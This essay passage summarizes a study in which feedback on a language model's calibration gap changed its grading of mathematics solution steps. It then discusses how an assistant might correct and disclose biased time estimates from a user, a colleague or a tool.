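Feedback can also reduce a source's bias. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a language model, which marked each step in solutions to mathematics problems as sound or unsound. The model was stricter than human experts, especially near the end of a solution. In the last fifth, it accepted 60% of steps, while the experts accepted 92%.

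The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts mark a sample of steps, and the researchers calculate how far the model's rate of "sound" verdicts differs from the experts' rate. They call this difference the calibration gap.
2. If the gap is more than two percentage points and more than twice its standard error, they describe it to the model in plain words. One message read "You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%". It also listed the kinds of step on which the model was too strict.
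3. The model grades new steps with this message in its instructions.
4. The researchers compare the new grades with a fresh set of expert marks and discard them if the gap has not shrunk.

On 1,000 new steps, one round of feedback raised the model's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7% and cut the gap from 7.8 to 0.9 points. Telling the model only the overall gap worked about as well as the full message.

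The model improved less than the gain in accuracy suggests. The experts accepted 91.6% of these steps, so a model that approved everything would have scored 91.6% and caught no mistakes. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback made the model less strict, but not clearly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

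Even so, rereading the steps had an advantage over adjusting the verdicts mechanically. When the researchers flipped enough verdicts at random to match the experts' rate, they also closed the gap, but they lost correct detections of unsound steps, and a combined score for finding such steps fell by nearly half. With the feedback, this score rose by about a third, because the model raised half as many false alarms and still caught about as many real errors.

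The results varied widely between types of material:

| Material | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.0% | 85.7% | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Science | 94.2% | 96.6% | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Web tasks, calibration set | 10.8% | 97.4% | 89.2 | 2.6 |
| Web tasks, balanced set | 50.8% | 61.0% | 0.4 | 38.6 |
| Logic | 94.4% | 94.0% | 4.8 | 4.8 |

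On the balanced web tasks, the model had almost no overall bias until the feedback gave it a large one. The check in the procedure's second step would have prevented this, because the initial gap of 0.4 points was too small to report. On the logic problems, the feedback did not help, and the final check discarded the new grades. Like correction, feedback works on bias but not on noise. When the researchers replaced the model's systematic errors with random ones, feedback barely changed its accuracy.

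Feedback can also lead to double correction. Before the feedback, an assistant could have corrected the model's share of sound steps in mathematics by adding 7.8 points. If it kept adding them afterwards, the result would be 6.9 points too high. Anyone who tells a source about its bias has to measure the bias again before correcting further reports.

The same goes for people, who are less predictable. A user who hears that her estimates are three days short may add three days, one day or a week. The assistant can no longer rely fully on her old record, and may need several more tasks to learn how she has responded. Until then, it can ask for her first guess as well as her final estimate, and apply the old correction only to the first guess.

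### A user, a colleague and a tool

Tools are the easiest case. If a thermometer reads three degrees too low, the assistant can correct each reading without telling the user, as long as it keeps the original. Correcting a person might offend them or overlook their private reasons for a report, but neither concern applies to a thermometer. The assistant should still tell the user about the fault if she reads the thermometer herself or if somebody could repair it. After a repair, the old correction would make every reading three degrees too high.

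Deciding whether to tell the user is harder when the biased informant is a colleague. Suppose the user asks for a project plan, and one of the estimates comes from a colleague whose tasks usually run four days over. If the assistant explains why it corrected his estimate, it reveals his record to someone whose opinion may affect his career, and he isn't there to dispute it. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the wellbeing of people in a conversation even when it isn't acting for them. But the assistant works for the user, and if it says nothing, she may base her project on an estimate the assistant expects to be wrong.

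Whether an explanation is appropriate also depends on who will read it. KIberblick describes a Model Spec example in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, the assistant might mention the colleague's overruns to the user in private but keep them out of a schedule the whole team can see. It could also suggest that the user ask him what his estimate includes. This gives him a chance to explain, and his answer may be more useful than the average of his past errors.

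When the informant with the biased record is the user herself, the simplest approach is to tell her about the bias. She already knows most of what the record contains and can check it. She is also the most likely to know why this task might be different.

### What to say, and when

If the record has only two late tasks, the assistant might say, "I've entered ten days. Your last two tasks took about three days longer than you expected, which may just be chance. Do the ten days include time for delays?"

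With a record of eight tasks, the assistant can be more definite: "I'd plan for 13 days. You said 10, but seven of your last eight tasks ran over, and the average overrun was three days. Have you already allowed for that?"

Both messages describe tasks instead of calling her an optimist, which would be harder to check and more likely to offend her. Both also ask whether she has already allowed for delays, so that the assistant doesn't correct for them twice. If she has, the assistant can shorten its forecast to about 11 days. If she hasn't but still wants ten, it can put ten days in the calendar and keep a record of its own forecast.

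How much the assistant should say depends partly on what is at stake. If her deadline is a month away, the assistant hardly needs to mention the correction. But if she has promised the work in 12 days, her estimate implies about an 84% chance of finishing in time, while the assistant's forecast implies about 26%. She needs to know this now, while she can still ask for more time or drop part of the work.

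The assistant should also consider how easily the user can undo the result. She can change a calendar entry in seconds, so the assistant can make the entry and explain it afterwards. An email that promises a delivery date is hard to take back, so the assistant should tell her about the informant's apparent bias before sending it, even if the evidence of bias is weak.

Other people's interests can also justify saying more. Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's decisions about matters within her own life and purview, which include her working hours. But if a client books a venue for day 11, a wrong estimate harms the client too. The assistant should then tell the user plainly that it doubts the date, and it should not present ten days to the client as its own forecast.

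For routine tasks, one conversation can replace most of the notes about individual corrections. The assistant can show the user her record once and ask whether to adjust her future estimates automatically, check with her each time or leave them alone. If she chooses automatic adjustment, the assistant can make later corrections without mentioning them and needs to raise the subject again only when her record changes or a task has unusually high stakes.
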